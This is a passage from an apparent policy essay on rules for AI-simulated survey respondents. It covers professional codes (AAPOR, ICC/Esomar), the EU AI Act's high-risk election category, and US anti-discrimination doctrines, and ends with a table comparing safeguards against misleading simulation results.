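
In June 2026, AAPOR's members decided that researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) also limits the term "participants" to human beings. Researchers must identify simulated cases, describe how they generated them, report the number of human responses, and state what human checking took place. A study that used only silicon samples would therefore have to report zero human responses, however many agents it used. Researchers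 must also disclose their instructions to chatbots, which could reasonably include persona prompts.

The ICC/Esomar code, revised in 2025, is more permissive and does not ban the word "survey". Researchers must tell a client when they use synthetic data or personas, and how much human oversight there is. When publishing findings, researchers and clients must disclose whether AI or synthetic data played a significant role. Unlike many professional rules, the code also places duties on the client, which matters because the client often writes the press release.

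Rothschild and colleagues rate simulated respondents as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, but they see value in having a model fill in a questionnaire before any human does, to find unproductive questions. They consider it riskier to use simulated answers to fill gaps in human data, and riskier still to replace people altogether. They avoid the term "synthetic sample" because no sample has been drawn.

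Neither code fully deals with false precision or selective reporting. AAPOR has specific rules on margins of error for random samples and for volunteer panels, but none for AI-generated answers, which it lists as a separate category. A firm that reports a 1.4-point margin of error for results from 5,000 agents would still break the general rule against claiming more confidence than the method warrants. The ICC/Esomar code prohibits "undue selectivity" in published findings, and AAPOR's members may not knowingly choose methods that yield misleading conclusions. But neither code requires a list of discarded runs, so selective reporting would be hard to prove.

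These rules also have less force when a simulation predicts behaviour. A pollster would immediately recognise the problem with "62% of residents support the fare", because it looks like a poll result. But "Ridership will fall by two points" looks like an ordinary transport forecast, and the ministry's modellers may never have heard of AAPOR and have not claimed to measure anyone's opinion.

### Where the law applies

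The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62*, this class includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, but excludes those whose output people are not directly exposed to. Suppose a campaign simulates 10,000 voters to choose among slogans written by its staff. Real voters see the winning slogan but not the simulation's output, so the system may well fall outside the high-risk class. A regulator could read the exception more narrowly, because its examples are administrative and logistical tools. If a language model writes the slogan itself, voters read its output directly and the exception does not apply.

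European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) concludes that the Act does not seem to protect elections well enough, because very few AI applications could easily be brought into the election category. A July 2026 amendment also postponed the duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for this group of systems. The election category would not cover a simulation of a bus fare in any case, because it has nothing to do with voting.

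Luo and colleagues point to two US legal doctrines. Under disparate-impact law, a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without enough justification, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court established this rule for employment in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971. The second doctrine, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, generally requires proof that officials meant to discriminate. Neither doctrine usually protects people for being poor alone, so low-income riders would need to show an effect on a protected group, such as a racial group.

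Luo and colleagues argue that both doctrines need a traceable decision by an identifiable actor, and that undisclosed design choices leave the people affected with nothing to challenge. This seems too strong where a council has voted to cut a bus route, because riders can challenge the vote and count who lost service without seeing the simulation. Hidden choices matter more when riders have to prove intent. Suppose analysts produced results by race, saw that Black residents would lose most, and published only a citywide average. The unpublished breakdown would show what officials knew, though knowing about a harm is not the same as intending it. A cautious city lawyer might advise against producing the breakdown, which would hide the harm from everyone.

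Disparate-impact law also lost much of its federal support in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). A remedy that depends on a federal agency bringing the case is therefore less useful than Luo and colleagues suggest.

### Safeguards compared

The table includes the rules above, along with robustness audits and correction with human answers. Its last column lists what each combination would still miss even if everyone applied it properly.

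| Failure | Safeguards that can catch it | What they leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumptions | An assumptions log with measured values, and help from the people simulated in designing the model | Assumptions that nobody thinks to measure and no participant notices |
| Fragile results | A robustness audit, checked by someone independent of the sponsor | A bias shared by every version tested |
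| Selective reporting | A list of all runs, held by an outside body from the start | Trial runs made before the list began. Neither professional code requires such a list |
| Misrepresented groups | Real answers from the group, participation in validation, and a prominent notice about anyone left out | People who are too few or too afraid to answer, and harms hidden inside an average |
| Hostile use | Restricted access to the model and twins, separate consent before targeting participants, and publishers who refuse unlabelled results | Anyone who builds a simulation privately and never publishes it |
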